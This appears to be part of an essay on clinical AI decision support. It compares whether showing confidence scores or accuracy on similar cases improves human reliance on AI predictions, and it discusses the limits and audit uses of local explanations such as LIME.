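Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini write in *Calibrating Reliance* that clinicians can misjudge an AI's second opinion by relying on it too much or by disregarding good advice. Software could help by warning that a patient differs from those in the training data, or by showing how certain a prediction is or how well the model performed on similar patients. The clinicians interviewed in Toronto had asked for a measure of certainty.

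*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) recommends the last of these for physicians. It cites an experiment with 272 participants in which showing the AI's performance on similar earlier cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) evidently describes this experiment. Its 272 participants were US adults from Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, rather than physicians recruited to make medical decisions. They used facts such as a person's age, education and working hours to guess whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year.

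The AI was a random forest that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a decision tree to predict its errors. The tree sorted the people in the cases into groups, and participants in one condition saw how often the forest had been right about each person's group. Every participant had 10 practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
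| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. People who were shown the AI's accuracy for similar people scored 2.5 percentage points higher than those shown the prediction alone, or one more correct answer in 40. An ordinary confidence score helped at least as much, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the newer signal.

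*Beyond Confidence Scores* also describes accuracy for similar people as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the figures in *Beyond Predictions* suggest the opposite. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that the signals were suitably low for half of them and misleadingly high for the rest. If 80% of people would follow a wrong prediction shown alone, the odds that Behzad and colleagues report imply that adding accuracy for similar people would reduce this to 69% when that accuracy was low and raise it to 88% when it was high. Adding a confidence score instead would change it to 71% and 92%, respectively. Accuracy for similar people may have misled people a little less than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

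Participants also learned the right answer after every guess, so they had 50 chances to discover when the AI failed. But a doctor who uses a one-year mortality score waits months to learn whether a single prediction was right. Xu and colleagues' skin disease experiments are another reason not to apply results from the public to doctors. Xu told MIT that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

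Other studies suggest that such signals help modestly and need testing themselves. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), showing people how uncertain an AI was made them slightly more accurate than showing the prediction alone, in tasks that included judging credit risks. According to *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), confidence scores are useful only if they match the AI's real accuracy, and those of deep learning models often do not.

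Reliability is also harder to define for a risk score than for a guess about income. If a model gives a patient a 30% risk and she dies, the score was not necessarily wrong. To check it, a hospital would have to look at earlier patients who resembled her and had similar scores. If 45% of 200 such patients died, the score is probably too low for people like her. With 200 patients, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. If the hospital requires a closer resemblance and finds only 20 patients, the margin grows to about 22 points, and the figure is of little use to the doctor.

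A hospital that finds such an error in a large group should correct the model rather than print a warning beside every score. Warnings are more useful for problems that retraining cannot fix, such as a record that lacks data from the patient's usual hospital.

### What local explanations can still do

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanation methods against experts who doubt that the methods are reliable or belong in guidelines. The defence is most convincing for explanations that developers read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey that found organisations often used explanations only internally, to look for faults.

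A developer can tolerate an imperfect explanation because she can test it. If LIME lists the patient's identification number among the reasons for a score, she can remove the number, retrain the model and see whether the accuracy falls. If LIME was wrong, she has lost only a few hours. A doctor making an urgent decision has no time for such an experiment.

Even Rudin gives an example in which an explanation would have helped. A neural network for chest X-rays had learned to react to the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine rather than anything about the lungs. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have revealed this. But she objects that a developer who explains a black box has two models to troubleshoot, because a strange result may come from either.

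Auditors can use explanations in the same way after a hospital starts using a model. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Ghassemi, recommends them for monitoring systems and catching flaws and biases. Ghassemi is a leading critic of explanations for individual patients, but she agrees with their defenders on this point. An auditor can compare explanations for thousands of patients, so the audit doesn't depend on any single explanation being right. Avati and colleagues suggest an audit of this kind, which treats strange explanations as an early sign that a model is going out of date.

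Local explanations can also help clinicians when no simple model is good enough, particularly if the clinician can check the evidence highlighted. If a model that reads doctors' notes gives a patient a high risk score and the software highlights "brain tumor", the doctor can open the note and see that it says "No brain tumor". She won't know how much that phrase added to the score, but she will have a good reason to distrust the score.
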